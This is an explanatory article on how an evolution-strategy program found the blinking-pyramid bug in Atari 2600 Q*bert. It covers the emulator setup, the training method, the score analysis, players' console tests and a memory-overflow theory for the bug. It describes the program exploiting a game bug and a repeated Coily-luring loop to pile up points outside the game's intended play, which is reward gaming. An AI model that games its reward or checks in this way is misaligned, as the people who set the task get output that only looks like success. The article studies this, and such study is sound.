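# Game bugs and supposed emulator flaws found by learning programs in Atari games

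## How a learning program plays an Atari game, and where a defect can lie

The Atari 2600 is a home video game console released in 1977. Since the early 2010s, AI researchers have used its games to test programs that learn by trial and error. Such a program receives the picture on the screen, chooses joystick moves and tries to score as many points as it can. A higher score usually, but not always, means better play. In 2018 one program kept scoring in Q\*bert after the game's pyramid of cubes had begun to blink, and another collected a key in Montezuma's Revenge that reappeared. The cause in such a case may be a mistake in the game, in the software that imitates the console, or in the research software around both, or there may be no mistake at all.

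### The console and its imitation

An Atari 2600 game is a program stored on a chip inside a cartridge. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) gives the typical size as 2 to 4 kilobytes. The console has a 1.19 MHz processor, a screen of 160 by 210 pixels and 128 bytes of working memory. Everything a game must remember from one moment to the next, such as positions, enemies, lives and score, has to fit into those 128 bytes.

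The console also has no room to store a picture, so the game's code has to produce the image line by line as the electron beam sweeps across the television screen. *CALE* (2024) recounts that designers had to write code that kept pace with the beam. The code had to move the enemies and add up the points in the time left over. These limits gave programmers good reason to leave out checks for situations that seemed impossible.

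Stella is a free emulator, a program that imitates the Atari 2600 on an ordinary computer. Bradford Mott wrote the original in the mid-1990s. Stella reads a copy of the cartridge's contents (a ROM file), carries out the same instructions that the console's processor would, and imitates the video chip and the timer. If the imitation is exact, the game behaves as it did in 1983, including its bugs.

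Bellemare and colleagues built the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) on top of Stella so that a learning program could play Atari games. It passes the program's joystick moves to Stella and sends back the screen and the score. A fast computer can run it at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times the speed of a real console.

The age of the Stella code inside ALE matters because emulators improve over the years. In March 2018, in a forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018), a Stella developer who posts as stephena recalled that ALE used "something like a 3.x version". The source code suggests an older one. Docs.rs' *ale-sys 0.1.2*, a package for the Rust programming language, contains a copy of ALE whose Stella version file gives the version as 2.4.2, with a date of August 2007 and stephena's user name on the last change. The interface file in the same package identifies the copy as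 ALE 0.6.0, which was the latest official release throughout 2018. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026) date 0.6.0 to December 2017 and 0.6.1 to November 2019.

Many researchers used the copy of ALE inside OpenAI's Gym, a popular collection of test environments, rather than the official release. According to the 2021 announcement *The Arcade Learning Environment: Version 0.7*, that copy had fallen behind the official release, so it probably did not include a newer version of Stella.

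Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2026) still describe ALE as based on Stella in *ale-py 0.12.1*, the August 2026 package. The release notes up to May 2026 list repairs to the emulator code and the removal of parts of it, but no replacement by a newer Stella. ALE therefore most probably still runs the 2007 core with patches.

### Frames, steps and rewards

The game draws 60 frames a second. As Castro (2025) describes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, the learning program sends an action to ALE, which passes it to Stella. Stella advances the game, and ALE extracts the new screen, the reward and any signal that the player has lost a life. The 18 possible actions are the nine joystick positions, each with or without the fire button.

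Each such exchange is called a step. By default, ALE or the software around it repeats each action for four frames, so the program makes 15 choices per second. The program usually receives the last four observations together, because a single image does not show which way anything is moving. Each observation merges two successive frames, because many games draw some objects only on every other frame. The slow fade of 1970s televisions hid this flicker.

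The reward is the change in score. For each supported game, ALE has a short piece of code that reads the score from the console's memory and subtracts the previous value. Similar code works out how many lives remain and whether the game is over. An episode runs from a reset until the game ends or a frame limit is reached. Bellemare and colleagues needed that limit for games such as Tennis, where a program could make the game last forever by never serving.

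Two common settings change what a program can learn from the score. Many researchers clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that one configuration works across games. Castro points out that the program then can't tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. Some software also ends the training episode whenever the player loses a life. Castro found this setting on by default in two widely used libraries and off in two others. When it is on, a trick that loses a life now but earns more points later is much harder to learn.

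ALE can also save and restore a game, which is impossible with a cartridge in a real console. A saved state holds the memory, the processor's registers and the address counters, so a researcher can return to the same instant any number of times. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) uses this in a search. A group of game copies, 32 in some experiments, plays at random, and whenever one copy dies, the search overwrites it with the state of the most successful survivor.

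### Why researchers add randomness

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, so in almost every game the same moves from the same start lead to the same result. A program can therefore do well by memorizing a sequence of moves without reacting to the screen. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) with the Brute, a deliberately crude method that follows the best sequence it has found so far and occasionally tries a random change. In Space Invaders, the Brute averaged 1,432 points, against 673 for DQN, the best-known neural-network method of the time.

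One of the two usual remedies is the no-op start, in which the episode begins with a random number of idle steps, up to 30, so that the program meets a slightly different situation each time. Machado and colleagues thought this too weak, since everything after the idle steps remains predictable, and in Freeway the idle steps have no effect. A program can also still trigger a bug with perfectly timed moves, and they gave Q\*bert as the example.

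Their own remedy was sticky actions, in which ALE repeats the previous action at each frame with a fixed probability, normally 0.25, instead of carrying out the new one. A new action therefore starts on time with probability 0.75, and k frames late with probability 0.25ᵏ × 0.75. The average delay is only a third of a frame, which hardly affects ordinary play. But a trick that needs ten changes of direction, each on exactly the right frame, works with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 percent. In Space Invaders, sticky actions cut the Brute's score to 148 points, while DQN scored 687.

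Bellemare and Machado (2017), in *Introducing the ALE 0.6*, explained that people were worried that programs were learning "frame-perfect" play. The option had existed since 2015, but few had noticed it. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* now urge researchers to leave it on and to report the setting. A result from 2018 may have been obtained with the option on or off, so one has to check.

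### Two ways to train a policy

A policy is the rule that picks an action from what is on the screen. In the cases that follow, the policy is a neural network that turns the pixels into a probability for each joystick action. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output.

Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts them on the basis of rewards received during play. The usual aim is to maximize the expected value of

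r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away (just under seven seconds of play) counts for about 37 percent of its value. An RL program thus learns most easily from points that arrive soon after the moves that earned them. Standard training runs are long. Machado and colleagues put the customary 200 million frames at about 38 days of continuous play.

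An evolution strategy (ES) ignores the individual rewards and uses only the final score of each game. It makes many copies of the policy with small random changes to the parameters, plays with each copy, moves the parameters to an average of the copies that scored best, and repeats. Points count the same whether they came early or late, from good play or a glitch, so a copy that happens to get a large score pulls the average towards itself.

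Neither method comes close to trying every sequence of moves. Bellemare and colleagues calculated that one second of play allows 18⁶⁰ of them, roughly 10⁷⁵. The tiny share that training covers differs from the share human players cover, because people rarely spend weeks moving the joystick when nothing seems to be happening.

### Four sources of an unexpected score

A game bug is an error in the game's own program, so it also occurs on a real console. Bugs in these games are hard to examine because the publishers did not release the source code. *JAXtari* (2026), a project that rewrites Atari games in a modern language, gives the lack of source code as a reason for the rewrite.

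The emulator may imitate the console wrongly. Stella's developers corrected a typical flaw some time after version 2.6 of May 2008, according to the change log hosted on Launchpad. The way Stella set up the console's timer had caused some games to hang, including Summer Games. ALE's copy of Stella is older than that correction and may have had the same flaw. A subtler flaw is to produce a real effect too readily. In the Docs.rs copy of ALE, Stella has a function that imitates "frying", the old players' trick of flicking the power switch to scramble the memory. A programmer noted in a comment there that some effects, such as 255 lives in Battlezone, are easier to get with this code than on a real console. A learning program cannot use the function because it has only the joystick.

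ALE may also misread the game, so that the reward is wrong even though the score on the screen is correct, or the episode ends at the wrong moment. The Farama Foundation's notes list fixes to game-over detection in Q\*bert (2017), the count of lives in Gravitar (2019) and the end signal in Chopper Command (2022).

Finally, the game may be working as its programmer intended, with a rule that the researchers did not know about. Such an undocumented feature can look exactly like a bug to anyone who can see only the screen.

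An exploit, a repeatable way of gaining points, can come from any of these or from well-known rules. Machado and colleagues mention games in which a program scores best by collecting small rewards in a loop and ignoring what a person would consider the point of the game.

### Telling them apart

The table gives the result to expect from each test.

| Source of the score | Replay in the same emulator | Replay in another emulator or version | Replay on a real console | Trace of memory | Reading of the disassembled program |
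|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game bug | Happens again | Happens again | Happens again | A value changes at a moment or in a way that makes no sense in the game | A missing check or a faulty instruction |
| Emulator flaw | Happens again | Usually disappears | Disappears | Values part company with those on a correct emulator | Code that should do something else on the real chips |
| Reading error in ALE | Reward is wrong again | Score on the screen is normal | Score on the screen is normal | Score in memory is normal, reward is not | Score or lives stored in a way ALE does not expect |
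| Undocumented feature | Happens again | Happens again | Happens again | An orderly change under a fixed condition | A routine that produces the effect on purpose |

A replay in the same emulator shows only that the event was not an accident. In 2018, a replay could fail simply because the game behaved randomly. According to the announcement of ALE version 0.7, about 20 percent of the supported games had some hidden randomness because they generated random numbers from the console's starting state, which ALE did not yet control.

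Another emulator is a better test if it does not share the suspect code. Agreement between ALE and a newer Stella is weaker evidence than agreement between two emulators with separate origins, since a flaw from before 2007 could remain in both. The emulators must also run the same ROM file, because publishers sold different versions of a game for different regions' television systems. ALE now checks each file against a list of known copies.

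Reproducing the effect on a real console with an original cartridge rules out an emulator flaw. Failing to reproduce it is much weaker evidence, because the player may have acted a few frames late. The cleanest test is to feed the program's moves to the console electronically, but that requires a recording of them. Mhammedi and Cohan's search, for instance, keeps the game states it passes through and discards the moves, so anyone checking one of its discoveries on a console would first have to recover a sequence of moves that leads to it.

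The replays cannot distinguish a game bug from an undocumented feature, because both are in the cartridge's code and appear wherever it runs. Telling them apart requires examining the program. The easier part is tracing memory, since ALE can report all 128 bytes after every step, and comparing them before and after the event shows which values changed. Finding the instruction responsible requires a debugger and a disassembly, which is a translation of the cartridge's machine code into readable instructions. Stella includes a debugger, but ALE's maintainers removed it from their copy of Stella in 2021. The program is only a few kilobytes, so a patient person can read all of it. If the code tests for a particular condition and then does exactly what the researchers observed, the programmer almost certainly intended it, even if the manual doesn't mention it.

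## Q*bert: how an evolution strategy found the blinking pyramid

Q\*bert for the Atari 2600 is a 1983 Parker Brothers cartridge adapted from an arcade game. The player moves Q\*bert, a small hopping creature, around a pyramid of cubes. A cube changes color when Q\*bert lands on it, and the round ends when every cube has the target color. According to Arcade History's *Q\*bert [Model PB5360]*, this version has six rows of cubes, 21 cubes in all, while the arcade game had seven rows.

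Several creatures get in Q\*bert's way. Red balls roll down the pyramid and squash him. A purple ball rolls to the bottom and hatches into Coily, a snake that chases him. Sam, who is otherwise harmless, changes cubes back to their old color. The player starts with four lives and loses one when an enemy catches Q\*bert or when he jumps off the edge. After a fall, the next Q\*bert starts on the top cube. Players usually get rid of Coily by waiting until he is close and then jumping onto one of the flying disks beside the pyramid, so that the snake follows and falls.

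The player earns 25 points for each cube turned to the target color. The green ball, which freezes the enemies for a few seconds, is worth 100 points, Sam 300 and Coily 500. Finishing a round earns 3,100. The first round, with 21 cubes, is worth at least 21 × 25 + 3,100 = 3,625 points, most of them awarded at the end. Losing a life costs no points.

### The experiment

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) at the University of Freiburg tested whether a very simple evolution strategy from the 1970s could match the more elaborate one that OpenAI had applied to Atari games a year earlier. They were not looking for bugs. They ran the simple strategy, which they called canonical ES, on eight games: Alien, Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

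The policy was a neural network of the same shape as DQN's, with about 1.7 million parameters. It received the last four observations as gray images of 84 by 84 pixels and produced one number for each joystick action. Farama's *Qbert* page lists six actions: do nothing, press the button, and push the stick up, right, left or down. The program always carried out the action with the highest number, so the same four images always led to the same move.

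The researchers trained the network from scratch three times for each game, each time for 10 hours on 400 processors. They call this "5 hours" of training because 800 processors would have needed half the time. They also saved the network after 2 hours, or after a billion frames if that came sooner, and call that result "1 hour".

Some of their settings made unusual ways of scoring easier to find. An episode could last 25,000 steps, or nearly 28 minutes of play at four frames a step. OpenAI's method adjusted this limit during training, but the Freiburg group kept it fixed. In the version of the paper that they presented at a conference later in 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues explained that this had pushed the search from the start towards policies that do well in long games. Long episodes give a trick that earns points slowly but indefinitely enough time to build up a large score.

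The researchers also let each episode continue through all four lives, to allow strategies that extend over more than one life. They did not clip the rewards, so luring Coily to his death was worth as much as coloring 20 cubes. With clipped rewards, it would have been worth the same as coloring a single cube.

### How the search works

The search starts from a network with random parameters, written θ. Each iteration, or generation, then has four steps:

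1. Make 798 copies of θ and add a different random change to each. The change to copy i is σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of 1.7 million random numbers from a normal distribution and σ is a fixed step size.
2. Let each copy play one game from a no-op start of up to 30 idle steps.
3. Sort the copies by final score and discard all but the best 50.
4. Add a weighted average of those 50 random changes to θ.

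Each generation played 798 games because one of the 400 processors tested the current θ and the other 399 played two games each. The researchers tried keeping the best 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 or 400 copies. The best number varied by game, but they used 50 for all of them. They had also planned to let the algorithm adjust σ during the run, as is standard. But with that many games per generation, a run had time for at most a few thousand updates. With so many parameters, σ barely changed in that time, so they left the adjustment out.

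The last step is

θ_new = θ + σ (w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w₅₀ε₅₀)

where ε₁ now belongs to the best copy, ε₂ to the second best, and so on. The weights are

wᵢ = (ln 50.5 − ln i) / S

where S is the sum of (ln 50.5 − ln j) for j from 1 to 50, so that the weights add up to 1. Since ln 50.5 is 3.922 and S is 47.62, the best copy gets 3.922 / 47.62, or 8.2 percent of the update. The second gets 6.8 percent, the tenth 3.4 percent, the 25th 1.5 percent and the 50th only 0.02 percent. The first ten together account for 51 percent.

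### What a lucky game is worth

The formula uses the scores only to rank the copies. Suppose that the leading copies in a generation score about 17,000 points each and that one copy happens to find a way to score a million. That copy gets 8.2 percent of the update, the same share it would have got with 17,025 points. If the weights were proportional to the score, it would get about 55 percent.

Ranking limits the influence of flukes, but it also means that the search can find a very high-scoring policy and lose it again. With 1.7 million parameters, the random changes are almost exactly at right angles to one another, so the other 49 changes hardly move the policy towards or away from the lucky copy. The new policy ends up about 8 percent of the way there, and the next 798 copies start from that point. If the million points depended on a peculiarity of the one copy, or on the number of idle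 steps it happened to get, possibly none of them will repeat the score.

The trick has more influence on the update when several copies find it at once. A score of a million beats any ordinary score, so these copies take the top places. Five of them would supply 31 percent of the update, and ten would supply half. Once 50 of the 798 copies, about 6 percent, find the trick, they supply the whole update. The search therefore needs a policy close enough to the trick that small random changes produce it fairly often. After that, progress can be quick.

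This also means that the search passes only a set of network parameters from one generation to the next. These parameters make certain moves more likely when certain images appear. Unlike the Brute, the search does not store a winning sequence of moves.

### The blinking pyramid

In one solution that canonical ES found for Q\*bert, the program clears the first pyramid and keeps jumping from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game does not move on to the second round as it normally would. The cubes start to blink, and the score climbs very fast. Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported a score close to 1 million within the episode limit and wrote that this happened "for a reason unknown to us".

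They published a video of it, and the program's method looks bizarre. In a forum thread that LS650 (2018) started under the title *ai beats qbert in all new way*, the user Atariboy described how the program quickly throws away three lives by jumping off the bottom row, then clears the pyramid with its last life. No enemies threaten it while the cubes blink. Atariboy found it hard to believe that the program had learned all this and suspected a faulty emulator, but a player soon repeated the effect on a real console.

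The wasted lives are less strange given that losing a life doesn't lower the score. The search put no pressure on policies to avoid losing lives as long as the game lasted long enough to earn points. A policy that happens to jump off three times but ends the round in the right position gets the million points that more careful policies miss. The program also doesn't have to recognize that something has gone wrong with the game. A person who clears a pyramid usually waits for the next one, but the network keeps choosing the action with the highest number 15 times a second, even when there seems to be nothing to do.

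The program scored much faster than a player would in normal play. A score of about 975,000 in at most 25,000 steps means at least 39 points per step, or 585 points per second, which is like finishing the first round every six seconds. At 3,625 points a round, an ordinary player would need to clear about 270 pyramids to reach the same total.

Canonical ES also found a second way to score without finishing the first pyramid. The program lets Coily come right up to it, then jumps off the edge without using a disk. Coily follows and dies, the program collects 500 points, and the cycle repeats. This is one of the reward loops that Machado and colleagues had described a few months earlier, although 500 points is not a small reward in this game.

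The two versions of the paper explain the loop differently. In February 2018 the researchers thought that the program lost a life with each jump and that the points for Coily earned it a new one. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* repeated that explanation. By the time of the conference, the researchers had corrected it: the game does not count the fall as a lost life, and players already knew of the bug. The Atari Compendium, a collection of players' notes on Atari games, lists the older trick as a jump to the right off the top cube, whereas the program jumps to the left off the left-hand cube in the second row. The researchers did not say which training run produced the loop or how many points it earned.

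### The scores

At the end of each run, the researchers played 30 test games with the final policy, again from no-op starts. They tested the weighted average θ, not the best single copy, so any behavior seen in these games had become part of the average. The table gives the mean Q\*bert score and the standard deviation over the 30 games. The researchers sorted the three runs by score separately for each column, so the scores in a row do not necessarily come from the same run.

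| Canonical ES on Q\*bert | After "1 hour" | After "5 hours" |
|---|---|---|
| Best run | 8,000 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
| Middle run | 6,625 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 |
| Worst run | 5,850 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |

The blinking-pyramid network usually scored well below its mean of 263,242. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that 22 of its 30 test games ended with a low score. The scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation much larger than the mean.

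They did not list the individual scores, but a rough calculation, which is not in their paper, recovers them. Assume that 8 games all scored H points and the other 22 all scored L. Then the mean and the standard deviation give two equations:

(8H + 22L) / 30 = 263,242

(H − L) × √(8/30 × 22/30) = 433,050

The square root is 0.442, so H − L is about 979,000. Putting that into the first equation gives L ≈ 2,100 and H ≈ 981,000.

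This assumes that the researchers divided by 30 when they computed the standard deviation. Dividing by 29, as some software does, gives about 6,500 and 969,000 instead. The middle run suggests that they used 30. Every reward in Q\*bert is a multiple of 25 points, so a mean of 16,673.3 with such a small spread can only come from 28 games at 16,675 and two at 16,650. Dividing by 30 then gives a standard deviation of 6.2, the published value, while dividing by 29 gives 6.3. Scores in the best run must have varied somewhat within each group, so the estimates are good only to within a few percent for the high games and worse for the low ones. Still, eight games of roughly 970,000 to 980,000 points and 22 games of a few thousand fit the published numbers well and agree with the statement that the best games came close to a million.

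The policy set off the blinking pyramid in 27 percent of its test games and played badly in the other 22, scoring far less than the middle run, which scored about 16,700 every time. If the average of those 22 games was really 2,100, at most 12 of them can have cleared the first pyramid, because that alone is worth 3,625.

One success in three runs is also too little to estimate how often canonical ES would find the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues stressed that their results varied a great deal between runs with identical settings. In Breakout, for instance, the three runs ended with average scores of 106, 80 and 13.

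### Why the same network usually failed

When neither the policy nor the game involves chance, play from a given starting point can unfold in only one way. The researchers varied only the number of idle steps at the start. Unless the game had hidden randomness, the 30 tests sampled only about 30 possible games, and the policy reached the blinking pyramid in roughly a quarter of them. Any number of idle steps that led to the pyramid once would do so every time.

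An idle start shifts the game's timing relative to the program's without changing the rules or the pyramid. The program might make its first jump a few frames later, when a ball is already on its way down. The network then receives slightly different images from those in its successful games. At first, the same action may still have the highest number. But at some point two actions have nearly equal numbers, the small difference in the images changes which is higher, and Q\*bert jumps left instead of right. After that he is on a different cube, Coily turns in a different direction, and the two games have little in common.

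Ordinary play can survive this, because there are many orders in which to visit the 21 cubes and all of them earn the same points. In the table, each of the three policies got exactly the same score in all 30 test games after "1 hour", with or without idle steps. These identical scores are also good evidence that the experiment did not use sticky actions, which would have made the scores vary. To trigger the blinking pyramid, however, the program must solve the first level "in a specific sequence", according to the conference version of the paper. According to the Atari Compendium, players who repeated the moves also had to pause slightly before the first jump after the round. A policy that leaves its usual path anywhere in the first round will probably not trigger the effect. If it plays as it does in the video, it will also have thrown away three of its lives by then and have none to spare.

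The training did little to fix this. Each copy played one game from one random start, and the search ranked it on that result. A copy that could set off the bug only after 12 idle steps, and happened to get 12, ranked as high as one that could do it from any start. Over many generations, more reliable copies reached the top 50 more often, so the search favoured reliability somewhat. But a policy that succeeded in a quarter of its games was still well rewarded, as long as enough of its copies also succeeded.

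Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw the same weakness in other games. Their best Breakout policy dug a tunnel through the side of the wall, as good players do, but lost quickly with a few points when the start was different. They contrasted this with a 2017 argument by Joel Lehman and colleagues that evolution strategies favor networks that still work after small random changes to their parameters. That argument seems plausible, since the search judges a policy by how well its altered copies perform, but a network that tolerates changes to its parameters can still fail when the game changes a little.

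### What happens at a million points

A total near a million might not be real. ALE calculates each reward as the change in the score it reads from memory, so the rewards in an episode add up to the last reading minus the first. The total therefore cannot exceed the largest number the score counter can hold.

When a score counter passes its maximum, it rolls over to zero, and the reward, which is the change in score, becomes a huge negative number. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports this in Asterix, another Atari game. When a trained program that was playing almost perfectly reached 1 million points, its score returned to zero and it received a reward of minus 1 million. The paper recommends watching for very large negative rewards and ignoring them.

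The Q\*bert scores that ALE read averaged 263,242 over 30 games. Unless ALE corrects for the rollover in this game, which it did not do in Asterix, the score it reads must have at least six digits. A six-digit counter rolls over at 1 million, but the Atari Compendium says that Q\*bert's counter rolls over at 100,000.

If Q*bert's score counter has six digits, it rolls over at 1 million, close to where the best games ended. Chrabaszcz and colleagues attributed their figure of nearly 1 million to the episode limit of 25,000 steps, and they may be right. But a rollover would have kept the total below 1 million even in a longer episode. A copy that passed 1 million shortly before the end would have finished with only the few thousand points it earned afterwards. The search would then have ranked it below copies that scored slightly slower and finished just short of 1 million. The published averages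 fit both explanations. A record of the rewards at each step would settle the question, since a rollover would appear as a single reward of about minus 1 million.

Either way, the score counter in the game's own memory rose by hundreds of thousands while the first pyramid was blinking, so the points did not originate in ALE.

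## Q*bert: was it the game or the emulator?

Since ALE had read the score correctly, the fault was either in the game's code or in Stella's emulation of the console. Chrabaszcz and colleagues called it an "in-game bug" from the start, but they gave no cause and reported no test outside ALE. Atari 2600 players began looking into the question within days and had an answer about five weeks after the paper appeared. The cause of the bug is still unconfirmed.

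### What the arcade game's designer said

After the AI researcher Miles Brundage shared the paper on Twitter, Wired reporter Tom Simonite brought Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the original arcade game, into the conversation. According to The Verge's *A video game-playing AI beat Q\*bert* (2018), Davis said the scene "certainly doesn't look right" but doubted that the arcade version would do the same. He said he had not worked on the version in the video.

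Davis's remark fits either a bug in the game or a flaw in the emulator. The arcade machine ran his own code on different hardware, while the learning program had played Parker Brothers' Atari 2600 cartridge. AtariProtos' *Q\*Bert* credits Dave Hampton with programming that version. Neither a mistake by Hampton nor a flaw in the Stella emulator would appear in the arcade machine. eTeknix's *AI Re-Invents Rules To Beat Classic Arcade Game Qbert* reported that Davis thought the emulation software was probably involved, but the words other outlets quoted do not go that far.

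Some reports also misidentified the version of the game. ALE runs a copy of the cartridge's contents, but Knight, in *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug*, called it a PC port, and the BBC wrote that the researchers had used "an updated version". If either had been right, a test on an old console would have proved nothing. Because ALE uses the original program, a player with the cartridge can test the same one. According to AtariProtos, Atari reissued the game in 1987 with a new label and exactly the same program, so the later cartridge should work just as well. The separate version for European televisions is an exception because its timing may differ.

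### Why players suspected the emulator

In the comments under Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs* (2018), the user Tempest_2084 suspected the emulation because many players had spent years with the game and had never seen the pyramid blink like that. Atariboy, who doubted the video in LS650's thread, pointed to a similar case with Battlezone on one of AtGames' Flashback consoles, modern machines that play old Atari games. The game had continued after the last life, with an indestructible tank and a working score counter.

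In the thread that mckafka99 started on 1 March 2018, the user R.Cade reported trying and failing to move after completing a level, and wondered whether the researchers' emulator was at fault. ALE's copy of Stella was old, and in 2019 *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* reported that some games got stuck forever in ALE, even when the program kept choosing random actions. A Q\*bert round that does not finish seems related to that problem.

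Still, R.Cade's failure was weak evidence, because the timing may have been wrong. Other users guessed at the timing or joystick movement needed. CapitanClassic suggested pushing the joystick in opposite directions at once, which a worn or modified joystick might allow. The program can't have done this, because ALE's nine joystick positions include no such combination. Another user, carlsson, wondered whether finishing the round on the last life scrambled something in memory. No one in the threads reported triggering the effect by hand on a real Atari 2600, the test that jaybird3rd had asked for on the first day.

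### The test on a real console

On 28 March the user gsampson35, evidently the Glen Sampson whom the Atari Compendium credits, announced in mckafka99's thread that someone had found the trick. On 2 April he wrote that he had posted a video of himself doing the trick on his own console. His instructions were to follow the program's pattern through the first round, wait a split second when the round ends, and then move. Sampson found that Q\*bert could move only on the bottom two rows.

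The test did not use ALE, Stella or a neural network, so an emulator flaw cannot explain what he saw. This is one player's report, but the Atari Compendium also describes the glitched pyramid, both on a real cartridge and console and in Stella. Its entry credits Sampson, another player named Scott Stilphen, and the three researchers.

The blinking pyramid is therefore a game bug, unless Hampton put it there on purpose, perhaps as a hidden bonus stage. That seems unlikely because, according to the Atari Compendium, when Q\*bert reaches the top of the glitched pyramid, a black Coily appears, the graphics around the top become garbled and the round resets.

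### The pause before the first jump

According to the Atari Compendium, when players repeated the program's exact sequence of moves, on a console or in Stella, a red Coily appeared, the glitched round ended and the next round began normally. The glitch continued only if they paused slightly before the first jump after completing the round.

Most likely, the program's own game contained the pause and people copying its jumps from a video missed it. A list of jumps gives their order but not the frame on which each one starts, which also affects the game. The old Stella inside ALE may instead have run the game with slightly different timing, so that the same joystick moves had a different result. The console and Stella gave matching results, but these don't cover ALE's older copy. Replaying a frame-by-frame recording of the program's joystick actions on a console would settle this. In either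 case the bug is in the cartridge, and the only open question is whether the program's exact moves would trigger it on a console.

The program could easily produce such a pause. It chose an action every 67 milliseconds, so it only had to pick "do nothing", or a move that the game ignored, about four times in a row to wait a quarter of a second. Policies that jumped too early went on to an ordinary second round and scored a few thousand points, while those that happened to wait scored close to a million. The search could therefore favor waiting even if nothing in the network represented why it helped.

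The glitch occurs only if the round ends with the characters in the right places and Q\*bert then stays put briefly. R.Cade, who simply tried to move after completing a level, probably met neither condition. A person in ordinary play may meet one of them many times without ever meeting both.

Once inside, the program also had to stay there. According to the Atari Compendium, a player can return to the normal game by jumping onto the remaining disk at the lower left, and reaching the top resets the round. A jump off the edge would have ended the game, since the program was on its last life. To get near a million points, it had to avoid all three for many minutes. Its jumps looked random to the researchers, but they can't have been entirely random. Reaching the top by accident would at least have been difficult, because Q\*bert can climb only by jumping while the cube under him is blue.

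### Had nobody seen it before?

Most of the press presented the bug as a discovery. The BBC wrote that no human player was believed to have uncovered the program's tricks, and Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack* called it a "never-before-seen bug". The Verge was more careful, saying only that no human seemed to have found the exploit.

Two players disagreed almost at once. On 1 March, Mr SQL reported in LS650's thread seeing this mode once on real hardware, without knowing what had triggered it. A day later, in mckafka99's thread, FujiSkunk reported seeing it repeatedly, though never reliably. It happened when FujiSkunk moved the joystick while the game was still counting out the end-of-round bonus, to get a quick start on the next pyramid, and Coily always seemed to be on the board. Sometimes Q\*bert then fell off the bottom, and the next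 level began with a radically different color. FujiSkunk never noticed any extra points.

Both recollections came after the video, and people can easily fit an old, vague memory to something they have just watched. Some of FujiSkunk's details therefore prove little, because the video also shows the program moving after it finished the round. The odd color on the next level is better evidence, because the program stayed on the first pyramid and its video could not have suggested that detail. A player could check the color by triggering the glitch with lives to spare, jumping off and looking at the next pyramid. FujiSkunk's account also counts against carlsson's idea about the last life, because a player who goes on to another level after falling had a life left.

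So players had probably seen the bug before 2018, and the press claim is probably wrong on this point. But this doesn't show that they had exploited it, since neither player knew how to trigger it at will or reported using it for points.

### The theory about the countdown

George Phillips, another user in mckafka99's thread, linked to the moment in the video just before the bug starts, to help anyone looking for the cause in the code. In August 2018 a user named kisrael hoped that Thomas Jentzsch might look for it. Jentzsch was a sensible choice because he had published disassemblies of Pitfall and River Raid, which are included in Slocum's *MiniDig*. No explanation followed until 25 July 2020, when the user ChildOfCv posted one in LS650's thread.

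The question concerns a single byte of memory at address $D0 (the dollar sign marks a hexadecimal number). Retro Isle's *Combat Disassembly* explains that the console's 128 bytes sit at addresses $80 to $FF, so $D0 is byte 80, counting from zero. Memory was scarce, and *Entombed* (2018), an investigation of another Atari 2600 game, describes how that game's variables shared the 128 bytes with the stack, where the processor keeps temporary values, while the programmer hoped the two would never overlap. The hardware does not stop code that works on one variable from writing into its neighbor.

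ChildOfCv's explanation runs as follows:

1. The byte at $D0 holds the countdown for the end-of-round bonus. When it reaches zero, the round is over.
2. Just before it in memory is an array with the horizontal positions of objects coming down the pyramid. The array leaves out the top row, because objects first land on the second row.
3. Coily has a number that counts down through 14 animation states. At 7, the code chooses his next cube. It adds one to his target row if Q\*bert is below him and subtracts one if not, and it chooses left or right in a similar way. At 0, Coily appears on the chosen cube. While the number is above 14, he doesn't move.
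4. At the end of a round, the code sets this number to 32, which freezes Coily. If he had already passed 7 but had not yet moved, the number counts down past 7 again and the code adds a second step to the first. Players had seen the result in normal play, usually after the green ball had frozen Coily in the same way: he would suddenly advance two cubes.
5. In the program's game, the round ended with Q\*bert on the bottom row and Coily just above him. ChildOfCv guessed that the double step took Coily to row 7 of a pyramid with six rows.
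6. The code now writes Coily's horizontal position one place beyond the end of the array, which is the countdown. Because it keeps doing so, the countdown never reaches zero and the round never ends.
7. Coily is off the screen and stays there, because the code has no height for row 7 to compare with Q\*bert's. He can still be heard, because the game plays his sound when it reaches the decision about his next move, whether or not he then moves.

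If the array has one byte per row, row r is at $C9 + r. The second row is then at $CB, the sixth is at $CF, and a seventh would be at $D0, where the countdown is stored.

Besides explaining the endless round, the theory gives Coily a part in the bug, as FujiSkunk had suspected. It also explains the score if the game adds bonus points while the countdown runs. The explanation of the score is easy to check with a stopwatch. The bonus for a finished round is 3,100 points and the program earned at least 585 points per second, so the game should take about five seconds or less to add an ordinary bonus. If it takes much longer, an endless ordinary countdown can't be the whole explanation.

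It may explain the pause too, although ChildOfCv did not mention it. Coily's first choice has set his target to row 6. If Q\*bert is still on the bottom row when the number gets down to 7 for the second time, he is below Coily and the target becomes row 7. If Q\*bert has already jumped up beside Coily, the target goes back to row 5 and the countdown is safe.

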